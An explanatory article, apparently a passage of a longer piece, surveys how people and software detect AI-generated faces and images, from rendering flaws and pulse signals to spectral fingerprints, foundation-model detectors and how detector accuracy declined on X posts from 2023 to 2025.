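Generators got ears, Morelli's favourite detail, wrong for a similar reason. Ears sit at opposite edges of the face and hair often covers one, so a generator can produce two plausible ears that don't match, or only one earring of a pair. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* lists misshapen or unmatched ears and earrings as common rendering mistakes, along with misaligned teeth and unusual hairlines.

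The Leeds list comes from an experiment on whether people can learn to use such mistakes. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) showed people examples of the flaws and gave them feedback on practice faces. The training took five minutes and the experiment had 664 participants, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). Some participants were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a GAN released in 2021.

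After training, super-recognisers flagged 64% of the fakes and people of typical ability flagged 51%. These rates mean little without the false positive rates, which Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* gives as 37% and 49%. People of typical ability were therefore almost guessing after training, since they flagged real faces nearly as often as fakes. They still did better than untrained people of typical ability, who had done worse than chance. The super-recognisers had learned to tell fakes from real faces, but they too wrongly flagged more than a third of the real ones.

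### Hands and lettering

By 2023 the best-known image generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. They could make whole scenes from a written prompt, so there was much more that could go wrong. In March 2023 synthetic pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump being arrested spread widely online. Kamali and colleagues note that such pictures had distorted hands, items held in implausible ways, and shadows that didn't match the objects casting them.

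Hands are hard to generate because they take up little of most photographs, bend in many ways, and often hide some of their fingers. A generator can learn that a finger usually has another finger beside it without learning how many fingers a hand should have. Lettering is hard because small errors that would go unnoticed in foliage can turn a letter into a different one or an unrecognizable shape. Many generators also received their prompts as whole words or fragments of words, which gave them no direct information about spelling.

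Developers could correct both flaws directly. For their own test images, Kamali and colleagues built a process that found faulty hands and faces and regenerated those areas. *DiffDoctor* (2025) uses a flaw detector to improve the generator itself. For each pixel, the detector estimates the probability that it belongs to a flaw, such as a distorted hand, a distorted word or an extra finger. Training minimises the average of ‖Ĉ(x) − C(x)‖² over the images, where C(x) is the map of flaws marked on image x and Ĉ(x) is the detector's estimate. The resulting map shows where the generator needs correction. Investigators could use the same detector to look for fakes, so a detector that is good at finding these flaws also helps developers remove them.

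Lettering also improved. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it advertised legible text as a main feature.

Much has been written about these flaws in the generators of late 2026, but very little has been measured. Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (November 2026) treats mangled ears and surplus teeth as things of the past. That is probably right for ordinary portraits, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often this year's generators omit a blink, distort a pupil, add a finger or garble a sign. A misshapen hand may therefore still be good evidence that a picture is synthetic, though a normal one is hardly any evidence that the picture is real.

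### A heartbeat in the video

The pulse looked like a much safer tell, because nobody can see it and there was no obvious reason a generator would reproduce it. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the facial skin, which very slightly changes its colour. An ordinary camera records the change, and software can recover the pulse by averaging the colour across the skin and tracking that average over time, a technique called remote photoplethysmography.

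From about 2020, several groups built detectors on the assumption that generating a fake face destroys the pulse signal. FakeCatcher, for example, extracts pulse signals from three regions of the face and turns them into an image-like map, which a neural network classifies. But in 2019 another group had already found something like a heart rate in deepfakes. FakeCatcher's developers also found that frequencies too high for any human heart separated real videos from fakes better than the normal pulse range did, so their detector may have worked partly by picking up noise.

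Seibold and colleagues tested the assumption. They filmed twelve people in a studio under uniform light and recorded electrocardiograms of some of them at the same time. Their software tracks the face with a mesh of 918 triangles to cancel out movement. It keeps only frequencies between 0.7 and 3 hertz (42 to 180 beats a minute) and subtracts any signal that also appears in the background, such as camera noise. The differences between its heart rate estimates and the true rates had a standard deviation of 1.39 beats a minute with ten seconds of video and 4.15 with five.

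They then used the recordings as driving videos for deepfakes. The fakes had plausible heart rates that correlated significantly with those of the people in the driving videos, because the generator had carried over the faint changes in colour along with the expressions. The same was true of fakes in KoDF, a public collection from 2021, so the assumption was already wrong for at least some generators while people were still building detectors on it.

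This result applies to fakes driven by video of a real person. A video made entirely from a written prompt has no such source for a heartbeat, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have a pulse. However, other researchers have developed ways to add or alter a pulse deliberately, so a missing pulse is unlikely to remain a reliable sign of a fake for long. Seibold and colleagues suggest checking how blood flow spreads across the face instead of whether there is a pulse. Their evidence for this is preliminary, and a generator that copies colour changes more faithfully might copy the pattern too.

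### How often people are right

The two largest studies of human accuracy appeared in 2025 but collected their data in 2024, so they describe generators that are now more than two years old.

Kamali and colleagues generated over 3,000 images of people with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look fake at first glance. They put these on a public website with 149 real photographs. In the main phase, 37,568 participants made 539,749 judgements. They recognised 76% of the synthetic images and mistook 26% of the real ones for synthetic. The analysis leaves out images that more than 90% of people got right, so average accuracy would have been somewhat higher with the most obvious fakes included.

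Participants did better than chance. Of those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, a score that random guessing would produce about 1% of the time. They also did better with more time, recognising 72% of the synthetic images after seeing them for one second and 82% after twenty seconds. Most people spend less than twenty seconds on a picture in a social media feed.

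Participants also concentrated on the best-known flaws. Of the comments explaining why an image seemed synthetic, 61% mentioned anatomy, such as hands and eyes, and 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work or details that made no sense, such as slack guitar strings, straps that merge into jackets, and garbled lettering. When the researchers examined the harder synthetic images, they found flaws of this second kind in 59% and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comparison is rough, because a language model sorted the comments and the two sets of percentages cover different sets of images. Still, it suggests that people had learned to check anatomy but were overlooking flaws in objects and other details.

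Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz gave a lower figure. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 players made in the first eight days of August 2024. The synthetic images came from generators such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, with some older GAN faces. Players were right 62% of the time. They caught 63% of the synthetic images, and the published totals imply that they wrongly flagged about 40% of the real ones.

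Even 62% flatters the players a little. Roughly two-thirds of the images they saw were synthetic, so somebody who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. (The players had no way of knowing the proportion.)

The two averages aren't directly comparable. Every picture in the first study showed people, whereas the quiz included landscapes, on which its players did worst. Both teams also chose their pictures by hand, and that choice affects the average. Only three of the quiz's roughly one thousand images had success rates below 20%, and all three were real photographs. The lowest rate, 12.6%, was for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades looked still because of a fast shutter speed. Players did relatively well on Midjourney and DALL-E pictures, which have a polished studio look, but scored below 50% on GAN faces, which look like amateur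 snapshots. They seem to have been recognising the polished style, which real photographs can also have.

More recent work suggests that people struggle to recognise synthetic faces. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (October 2025) bases the claim in its title on pictures made with ChatGPT. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, describes research from two Australian universities in which many people relied on outdated cues and highly realistic faces fooled even some super-recognisers. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that synthetic faces can seem more authentic than photographs of real people, and that older adults show this bias more strongly.

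An expired tell can therefore be worse than no tell. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that distinctive or unusual features are now more common in real faces than in synthetic ones. People who learned that synthetic faces look odd still treat oddness as a warning, so they will flag real people and trust fakes.

### Training people to judge the whole face

Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, and her colleagues tried to turn this reversal into a method in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, June 2026). Dawel says in the university's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that they gave up on specific flaws because generators have become too good and fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious mistakes.

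Forty-five people rated about 100 faces on six qualities in a laboratory. The researchers told them which faces were synthetic but left them to work out that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Before and after this training, participants took tests with faces that were not in the training set.

In one test, participants saw three faces, two human and one synthetic, and had to pick the synthetic one. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Average accuracy was 40% before training and 80% afterwards. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. After training, they were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, which had not been true before.

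A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online, and Dawel and colleagues describe its results as equally strong. The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* reports a 30% improvement in both studies. That figure doesn't match a rise from 40% to 80% and may refer to a different test.

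This is a much larger effect than Gray and colleagues got by teaching people about ears and teeth, also with StyleGAN3 faces. But picking one fake out of three is easier than judging a single profile picture, because the participant can compare the faces and knows that exactly one is synthetic. It is also unclear how much the six qualities helped, because people who looked at a hundred labelled StyleGAN3 faces without rating them might have learned to recognise that generator's output.

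### Whether averageness will last

Dawel and colleagues call synthetic faces "hyperaverage". They argue that this averageness results from how generators learn, not from accidental errors such as a malformed ear. A generator composes a new face from patterns shared by the faces in its training data, and Miller et al. (2023) argued that such algorithms favour the most common patterns and may exaggerate them. Dawel and colleagues conclude that a bias inherent to generative AI "may offer a more durable defense" than image artifacts alone.

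Independent evidence indicates that the bias exists in more than one kind of generator. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured 1,200 faces: 400 photographs, 400 from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They used software to locate 478 points on each face, then calculated how far those points lay from the average real face of the same gender and racial group. The mean distance was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly, so both generators produced more average faces, although they work quite differently.

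But the difference is small compared with the spread of distances within each group (standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.014), so the groups overlap heavily. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, a detector using only this measure would have an AUC of about 0.64 for StyleGAN2 and 0.63 for Firefly. People didn't seem to use the measure either, since across all 24 combinations of source, gender and race, a face's averageness had no significant relation to how often people classified it correctly.

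This doesn't refute the training study, because the position of points on a face only partly determines how symmetrical, memorable or expressive it is. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% at separating real faces from synthetic ones, and concluded that the super-recognisers were sensitive to averageness. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that the findings differ because perceived averageness may not match geometrical averageness, or because super-recognisers may rely on some other cue and mistake it for averageness. If the second explanation is right, nobody yet knows which property of synthetic faces would have to persist for super-recognisers to keep their advantage.

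How average a synthetic face looks also depends partly on a setting. StyleGAN represents each face as a list of numbers, w, and has an average list, w̄. Users commonly replace w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where ψ is between 0 and 1. At ψ = 0 every face is the same average face, and at ψ = 1 w is unchanged. Raising ψ gives more distinctive faces, but they are also more likely to contain visible flaws, such as misshapen ears. Ivory and Nightingale note that diffusion models often cover the variety in their training images better than GANs and make fewer extreme errors, so their distinctive faces are probably less prone to these flaws.

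A generator can also depart from its usual style. Roca and colleagues point out that developers commonly tune diffusion models on human ratings of quality and attractiveness, which would favour pretty, conventional faces for as long as customers prefer them. But the same researchers got amateur-looking pictures from a model called Flux by asking for them in the prompt. Kamali and colleagues used small add-on models to give their synthetic people wrinkles. A prompt could similarly ask for a crooked nose or an awkward expression. Nobody has shown that this defeats the training, but a fraudster who has read about the six qualities has a reason to try.

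Dawel and colleagues tested only StyleGAN3, which was about five years old when the study appeared, and they say the clues may shift with other models. They hope to adapt the training by replacing the example faces, but have no evidence yet that this works. They also don't know how long the benefit of the training lasts. Averageness will probably remain a useful clue for longer than earrings, since it has appeared in generators of two different designs and developers have less reason to remove it. But if every new generator requires a new set of training faces, people will need retraining, much as the old lists of flaws needed updating.

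Even if synthetic faces continued to look more average than real ones, that would help people detect only faces of invented people, because a deepfake of a particular politician or relative has to reproduce that person's distinctive features.

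## Statistical traces that software looks for

Software can measure differences between synthetic and genuine images that no viewer can see. A synthetic face may have matching earrings and an unremarkable nose but still contain a faint, regular pattern left by the generator. Several ordinary steps in generating an image leave such patterns, and enlargement is the easiest to understand.

### How enlarging an image copies its spectrum

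A generator usually starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in several steps to the size of a picture. We can see the effect of this enlargement by treating a row of pixels as a sum of waves, where slow waves carry broad shading and fast ones carry fine detail. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per sample, which here means per pixel. The fastest wave that pixels can represent alternates between light and dark at every pixel, so its frequency is 0.5 cycles per sample. The *spectrum* of the row lists how strong each frequency is.

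One way to double the length of a row is to insert a zero after every value and then run a filter along the row to fill the gaps. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved what the zeros do to the spectrum. If the original row has N values and spectrum X(k), the new row has 2N values and a spectrum X′(k), where

X′(k) = X(k) for k < N, and X′(k) = X(k − N) for N ≤ k < 2N.

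The original spectrum therefore appears twice, once in its proper place and once among higher frequencies that should be empty.

Take a wave at 0.1 cycles per sample, which repeats every ten pixels. With the zeros inserted it repeats every twenty, so its frequency falls to 0.05. But the zeros also make the row flicker, and the result equals the sum of two equally strong waves:

½ cos(2π · 0.05n) + ½ cos(2π · 0.45n)

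The wave at 0.45 is the unwanted copy. An ideal filter would remove everything above 0.25, because nothing in the original row can end up there, but real filters leave some of it. Pixel doubling, which repeats each value, is the same as inserting zeros and then adding each value to the one before it. That filter multiplies a wave of frequency f by 2cos(πf), which is 1.98 at 0.05 and 0.31 at 0.45. The copy is left with about 16% of the original wave's amplitude, which makes it 16 decibels weaker. Linear interpolation fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours. It multiplies a wave by 2cos²(πf) and leaves the copy about 32 decibels weaker.

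Many generators instead use *transposed convolution*, in which the filter's values are learned during training. The learned filter is not guaranteed to weaken high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues show a synthetic face in which two successive enlargements left a faint checkerboard texture and bright spots in the spectrum, a quarter and three-quarters of the way across. A stronger filter can suppress these traces, but it can also blur the picture. *The Devil is in the Upsampling* (2023), a study of networks that remove noise from images, found that filters that leave more of the copy produce fine texture better.

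Networks that generate sound as a waveform, as many speech synthesisers do, can leave the same kind of trace. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) shows that enlarging a signal can add a steady tone at the sampling rate divided by the enlargement factor. If a network quadruples a signal to reach 16,000 samples a second, the tone is at 4,000 hertz. It can come from an uneven learned filter or from a constant offset in the signal. For example, a row of ones with three zeros inserted after each repeats every four samples, which produces a 4,000-hertz tone. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) found that offsets can produce the stronger tone, and that interpolation weakens the frequencies where the tone appears. Neither paper measured how well these tones identify synthetic speech. A traditional telephone line carries little above 3,400 hertz, so it would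 remove the 4,000-hertz tone.

### Fingerprints in the noise

The subject of a picture usually hides the faint pattern that a generator leaves in it. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, extracted this pattern by borrowing a technique for identifying cameras, whose sensors leave a slight pattern on every photograph. They used a few hundred images from one known generator. A denoising filter f estimates the content of each image X, and subtracting the estimate leaves a noise residual, R = X − f(X). Each residual contains the generator's fixed pattern plus random noise. Averaging 512 residuals shrinks the random part by a factor of about 23 (the square root of 512) and leaves the pattern, which the researchers call a fingerprint.

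To test a new image, the program computes its residual and correlates it with the fingerprint. The result is near zero if the two are unrelated and clearly higher if that generator made the image. The AUC was 0.990 for a GAN that turned oranges into apples and 0.998 for one that made images of kitchens. These figures measure how well the right fingerprint stands out from the wrong one, not how well the program separates fakes from photographs. In a larger test with twenty GANs and two cameras, the program identified the correct source 90.3% of the time. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) also traced images to particular GANs, using a network that learned the fingerprints.

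An investigator can use a generator's fingerprint only after collecting images from that generator, and some fingerprints are faint. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) averaged 1,000 residuals from each of ten generators to estimate its fingerprint. The fingerprints of the GANs, Stable Diffusion and two other diffusion models had strong spectral peaks. The peaks were much weaker for DALL-E 2 and ADM, which were also the hardest diffusion models to detect.

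### Training a classifier on one generator

Developers can train a classifier without first isolating the pattern themselves. They train a neural network on a large set of images labelled real or synthetic until it separates the two groups. The network then gives each new image a suspicion score. Because it learns the tells during training, its developers may not know what they are.

Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier the spectrum of each image instead of its pixels. They trained it only on pictures of horses and tested it on 14 kinds of picture from CycleGAN, a generator that converts one kind of image into another. The spectrum version averaged 92.9% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a pixel version. They then passed real horse photographs through a simulated generator designed only to reproduce them, so the copies differed from the originals mainly in the traces of processing. A spectrum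 classifier trained on these originals and copies, without any CycleGAN images, averaged 94.0%. This is good evidence that the classifier was responding to traces of enlargement rather than to anything odd about the horses.

In 2019 researchers generally expected a classifier to do badly on a generator that was missing from its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported an exception in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a standard image classifier on 360,000 images from one GAN, ProGAN, and as many real images, then tested it on eleven generators. The classifier's average precision, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, was 98.5% on StyleGAN, 96.8% on CycleGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN, where guessing would score about 50%. It also worked on StyleGAN2, which came out after they had first written the paper.

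Much of this depended on blurring and compressing some of the training images. That step raised the score on a generator called GauGAN from 67.0% to 98.1%, but lowered the score on a face-swapping program from 98.2% to 66.3%. Blurring probably made the classifier ignore the finest detail, which helps when generators differ in that detail but hurts when a program leaves few other traces.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the generators shared some systematic flaws. This was plausible because all eleven built images by repeated convolution and enlargement, but the "for now" in the paper's title was sensible. Within months, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) concluded in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

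The choice of score explains part of the disagreement. AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but anyone who uses the detector has to pick one. When Corvi and colleagues tested Wang's classifier on StyleGAN2, its AUC was 0.973 but its accuracy at the standard threshold was only 74%.

More recent work attributes detectors' failures on new generators to narrow training data. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Detectors Fail* that developers usually collect synthetic images with fixed prompts and default settings, so even a huge collection covers only a small part of what one generator can produce.

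### Traces as design choices

In 2020, it looked as though every generator might have to leave a distorted spectrum, which detectors could rely on indefinitely. In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) reduced each image's spectrum to a curve of strength against frequency. A simple classifier given only this curve separated real faces from synthetic ones with up to 100% accuracy on public test sets. Transposed convolution left too much energy at high frequencies, and interpolation left too little.

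The same paper showed how to correct the distortion. GANs had never learned to match real spectra because their training didn't ask for it. Durall and colleagues added a term that did:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × spectral penalty

The spectral penalty measures how far the spectral curve of the synthetic images is from the average curve of real images, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty and larger filters after the last enlargement together brought the curves of the tested GANs close to the real one.

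Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, found that even the penalty was unnecessary. They took three GANs and changed only the last enlargement step. Every version that inserted zeros had the excess at high frequencies, while 22 of the 24 versions that interpolated avoided it. An existing detector that relied on the excess caught 68% to nearly 100% of images from the altered versions that still inserted zeros, but less than 0.5% from any version that interpolated. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also noticed that the code published by Durall's team already interpolated in the last step, so the penalty may have contributed little to that team's success.

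One popular component caused the excess, which earlier papers had described as a systematic shortcoming of such generators. Developers could replace that component for reasons unrelated to detection. The experiments covered only the highest frequencies in a few small GANs, so they don't show that a generator can avoid every trace. But they show how easily researchers can mistake a common design for a necessary one when all the generators they examine share it.

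### Why compression and resizing weaken the traces

Many of these traces are at high frequencies, which websites discard to save space. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a mixture of frequencies and rounds their strengths. It rounds the strengths of the high frequencies most coarsely, many of them to zero, because people hardly notice the loss.

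Shrinking a picture removes them more directly. If a website halves the width of the enlarged row from the worked example, the new row can't represent frequencies above 0.25 cycles per old pixel. A proper resizing program filters those out first, including the copy at 0.45. The genuine wave at 0.05 remains and returns to its original frequency of 0.1, now measured in cycles per new pixel.

Corvi and colleagues measured the drop in performance for four detectors trained only on ProGAN images. They cropped each test image at random, resized it to 200 × 200 pixels and compressed it, roughly as a social network might. The table gives averages over twelve generators.

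| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.527 | 70.5% | 52.7% |
| Classifier that judges small patches | 0.832 | 0.692 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Classifier trained with blur and compression (Wang and colleagues) | 0.786 | 0.750 | 59.5% | 55.8% |
| Similar classifier that keeps full resolution in its first layers | 0.928 | 0.908 | 75.8% | 61.5% |

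The spectrum classifier's accuracy falls almost to chance after the processing, as expected, because it depends on fine, regular patterns. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss. Before the processing, only the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed, by the camera, so a detector could score higher by picking up traces of that compression.

The last detector in the table still ranks images well after processing, but its accuracy drops sharply because the scores have shifted and the old threshold no longer fits. Corvi and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a combined detector from 64.5% to 87.8% by resetting the threshold with just two real and two synthetic examples for each generator, but an investigator with one anonymous picture has no such examples to use.

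### Reconstruction error

Another group of methods measures how well part of a generator can reproduce an image. Stable Diffusion and many similar generators are *latent* diffusion models, which remove noise from a small compressed representation instead of the full picture. They use an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture and whose decoder turns the compressed version back into pixels. The decoder produces every picture from such a generator, so the autoencoder should be able to reproduce those pictures closely. It should reproduce photographs less closely, because they contain detail that the decoder can't quite make.

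Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this into a detector that needs no training. The input is an image x and one or more autoencoders. The program encodes and decodes the image and computes

error = d(x, D(E(x))),

where d is a measure of visual difference based on how an image-recognition network responds to the two versions. It repeats this with each autoencoder and keeps the smallest error. A low result suggests a synthetic image. The program can also map the error across a picture, which can reveal a synthetic patch in a real photograph.

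With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, AEROBLADE detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of images from seven generators, including three versions of Midjourney. Midjourney's autoencoder was secret, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 reproduced Midjourney's images almost as well as it reproduced Stable Diffusion's. A poorly matched autoencoder can ruin the method. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with the right autoencoder and 0.543 with the one from another generator, Kandinsky. Simple pictures such as logos are also difficult, since an autoencoder reproduces flat areas well whether or not they are synthetic. Newer designs such as PixelDiT, released in November 2025, generate pixels directly, so they have no autoencoder for AEROBLADE to use.

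An earlier method, DIRE, reconstructed the image by running a full diffusion process backwards and forwards, then trained a classifier on the differences between the image and its reconstruction. When Ricker and colleagues ran the published version, it labelled almost everything synthetic. They suspect that its developers had saved the training data for real images as JPEGs and the data for synthetic images as lossless PNGs. If so, the classifier had learned to recognise a file format, which worked well on the original data but had nothing to do with generators.

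### Features from pretrained vision models

The best results now come from detectors built on large pretrained image models. CLIP learned to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, and DINOv3, a more recent model from Meta, learned from pictures alone, but neither learned to detect fakes. In these detectors, the pretrained model converts an image into a list of numbers, h, called features, and a simple classifier computes a score w·h + b. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, while the pretrained model stays frozen. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) traces the approach to UnivFD, a 2023 detector built on CLIP.

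UnivFD, an early detector of this kind, caught about 60% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 21% from Midjourney 5.1 when Ricker and colleagues allowed it a 5% false positive rate. Larger vision models have improved the results. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained simple classifiers on 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs, then tested them on ten generators. The average AUC was 0.849 with a version of CLIP and 0.988 with the largest DINOv3. The DINOv3 detector's AUC rounded to 1.00 on PixelDiT, which works quite differently from Stable Diffusion. Its lowest score was 0.922, on Adobe Firefly.

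This detector also shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels before analyzing it, which should destroy most high-frequency traces. JPEG compression and further resizing did little harm to its performance, although strong blur and noise did hurt it. The detector must therefore be using something other than high-frequency traces.

To find out what the detector was relying on, Cozzolino and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make near-identical copies of 1,000 photographs, partly adding noise to each one and then removing it. The detector's scores rose past 0.5, into the synthetic range, well before the copies looked any different from the photographs, so it was not relying on visible errors such as misshapen hands or impossible shadows. The researchers then combined the low frequencies of each copy with the high frequencies of its photograph, and the detector generally still classified the result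 as synthetic. The reverse combination scored closer to real. This showed that the differences the detector picked up were mostly at low and middle frequencies, which compression damages least.

Cozzolino and colleagues also found that the copies varied less than the photographs. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of the total variation in direction j. If four directions have equal shares, it is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The copies' effective dimensionality fell as the regeneration went deeper and never fully recovered. This may be related to the fact that synthetic faces seem more average than real ones, although they measured Stable Diffusion's internal representation rather than faces. They studied only two versions of Stable Diffusion in this way and don't know why the traces arise. Nobody yet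 knows whether these traces are harder to avoid than the high-frequency excess was.

Researchers also disagree about which features to use. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) found that frozen DINOv3 features carry over to new generators better than adapted CLIP-type models, and suggests that training on captions leads CLIP to learn object categories rather than fine visual regularities. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found the opposite with a method that disturbs an image slightly and doesn't train on fakes. Both DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much worse than CLIP, perhaps because they learn to ignore small local changes. Its DINOv3 model was one of the smallest, which is a disadvantage, but its DINOv2 model was large. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that ignoring delicate high-frequency traces hurts a detector that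 relies on them but helps one that relies on broader differences.

It is also unclear whether the large model should stay frozen. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that nearly all the leading entries in the latest robustness test use DINOv3, but that studies reach opposite conclusions about how much to retrain the model. The simple classifier's starting weights matter too. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* used another vision model, PE, and set the classifier's starting weights from PE's representations of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo". This raised the average score on nine sets of internet images from 84.8% to 92.9%.

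Using several detectors may help, since they have different weaknesses. In *EvoGuard* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses among existing detectors for each image, compares their answers and consults another if they conflict. Operators can add a new detector without retraining the system, but it still needs at least one detector that recognises the image.

### Modelling genuine images

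All these methods learn at least partly from what generators do, and generators change. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed learning what genuine photographs have in common instead. They argue that the physics of light and the construction of cameras keep these common features relatively stable. Morelli similarly used securely attributed works to establish how each painter typically painted ears before he examined a doubtful work.

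Real-centric Envelope Modeling (REM) trains a detector to separate real photographs from "near-real" images that fall just outside their range. To make a near-real image, REM encodes a photograph with an autoencoder, adds a little random noise to some of the compressed values and decodes the result. The new image has the same content but slightly different statistics. By learning to separate the two kinds of image, the detector, which is built on DINOv3, draws a tight boundary, or envelope, around the real photographs. Training also penalises the detector if its features shift inconsistently when an image is degraded. The trained detector gives each new image a score for whether it falls inside the boundary.

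Liu and colleagues report the detector REM's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real images passed and the share of fakes caught. REM scored 97.9% on AIGCDetect, a public collection covering 17 generators. They also built a harder test, RealChain, with 7,000 real images and 7,000 from six recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0. On clean files, REM passed 94.7% of the real images and caught 87.9% of the fakes, a balanced accuracy of 91.3%. After the researchers put the images through random chains of uploads, downloads, filters, stickers, crops and screenshots, REM's balanced accuracy fell to 84.2%, while the best of the nine older detectors they compared fell to 65.8%.

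That is a large improvement, but REM wrongly flagged 14.7% of the degraded real images. If a website checked 10,000 degraded images, 100 of them synthetic, REM would catch 83 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,455 real ones.

Most of REM's resistance to degradation seems to come from the vision model and from training on degraded images, so it is also unclear how much modelling genuine images contributes to the improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained the same DINOv3 model on ordinary synthetic images, with the same kinds of degradation added, it scored 73.4% on the degraded test, better than all nine older detectors. Removing the part of REM that keeps features consistent under degradation lowered its score by 16.4 percentage points, while removing the noise that makes the near-real images more varied lowered it by only 3.4.

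The REM detector still learns partly from synthetic flaws. Its near-real images come from an autoencoder, a component that many generators share, so it may partly be learning to recognise autoencoders. It must be learning something else too, because it also scored 99.4% on BigGAN and 95.1% on StyleGAN, which don't use one.

Genuine photographs probably change over time too. Phones now merge several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges before anyone sees the picture, and each new phone model does this a little differently. A detector that accepts only images closely resembling older photographs could start flagging a new phone's pictures, even if generators hadn't changed.

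## How quickly detectors lose accuracy

A test on one collection of images measures how well a detector works on that collection, but not how long it will keep working. New generators come into use after a detector's training ends, a change researchers call *generator shift*. To measure its effect, they have to test the detector on fakes from successive periods without updating it.

### Three years of fakes on X

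The most direct measurement uses posts on X, where volunteers can add explanatory notes to misleading posts through Community Notes. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a dataset called CONVEX from notes about pictures and videos. They sorted the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media and AI-generated media. They tested detectors on the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classed as AI-generated, and on an equal number of real images with false captions, matched by year.

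They ran six detectors on these images without further training. SPAI, RINE and BFree are specialised programs. The other three are general *vision-language models*, which accept images and text and answer in text: Google's Gemma 3 27B, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers gave these models only the image and asked for one label, AI or real.

GPT-5-mini had the best overall accuracy, 69.9%, just ahead of Gemma 3 at 69.6%. BFree was the best specialised detector at 62.4%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers grouped the images into six-month periods, they found that every detector's true positive rate fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points between early 2023 and late 2025. The table shows the four detectors for which they give figures for both periods.

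| Detector | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 | False positive rate, all three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.69% | 39.34% | 30.54% |
| BFree | 70.66% | 41.73% | 27.81% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.15% | 62.22% | 31.00% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.12% | 45.67% | 21.16% |

False positive rates stayed roughly stable, so the loss came almost entirely from missed fakes. The stable rates don't show whether new phone cameras will cause false alarms, because the researchers matched real images by the date of the post, and pictures with false captions are often reused old photographs.

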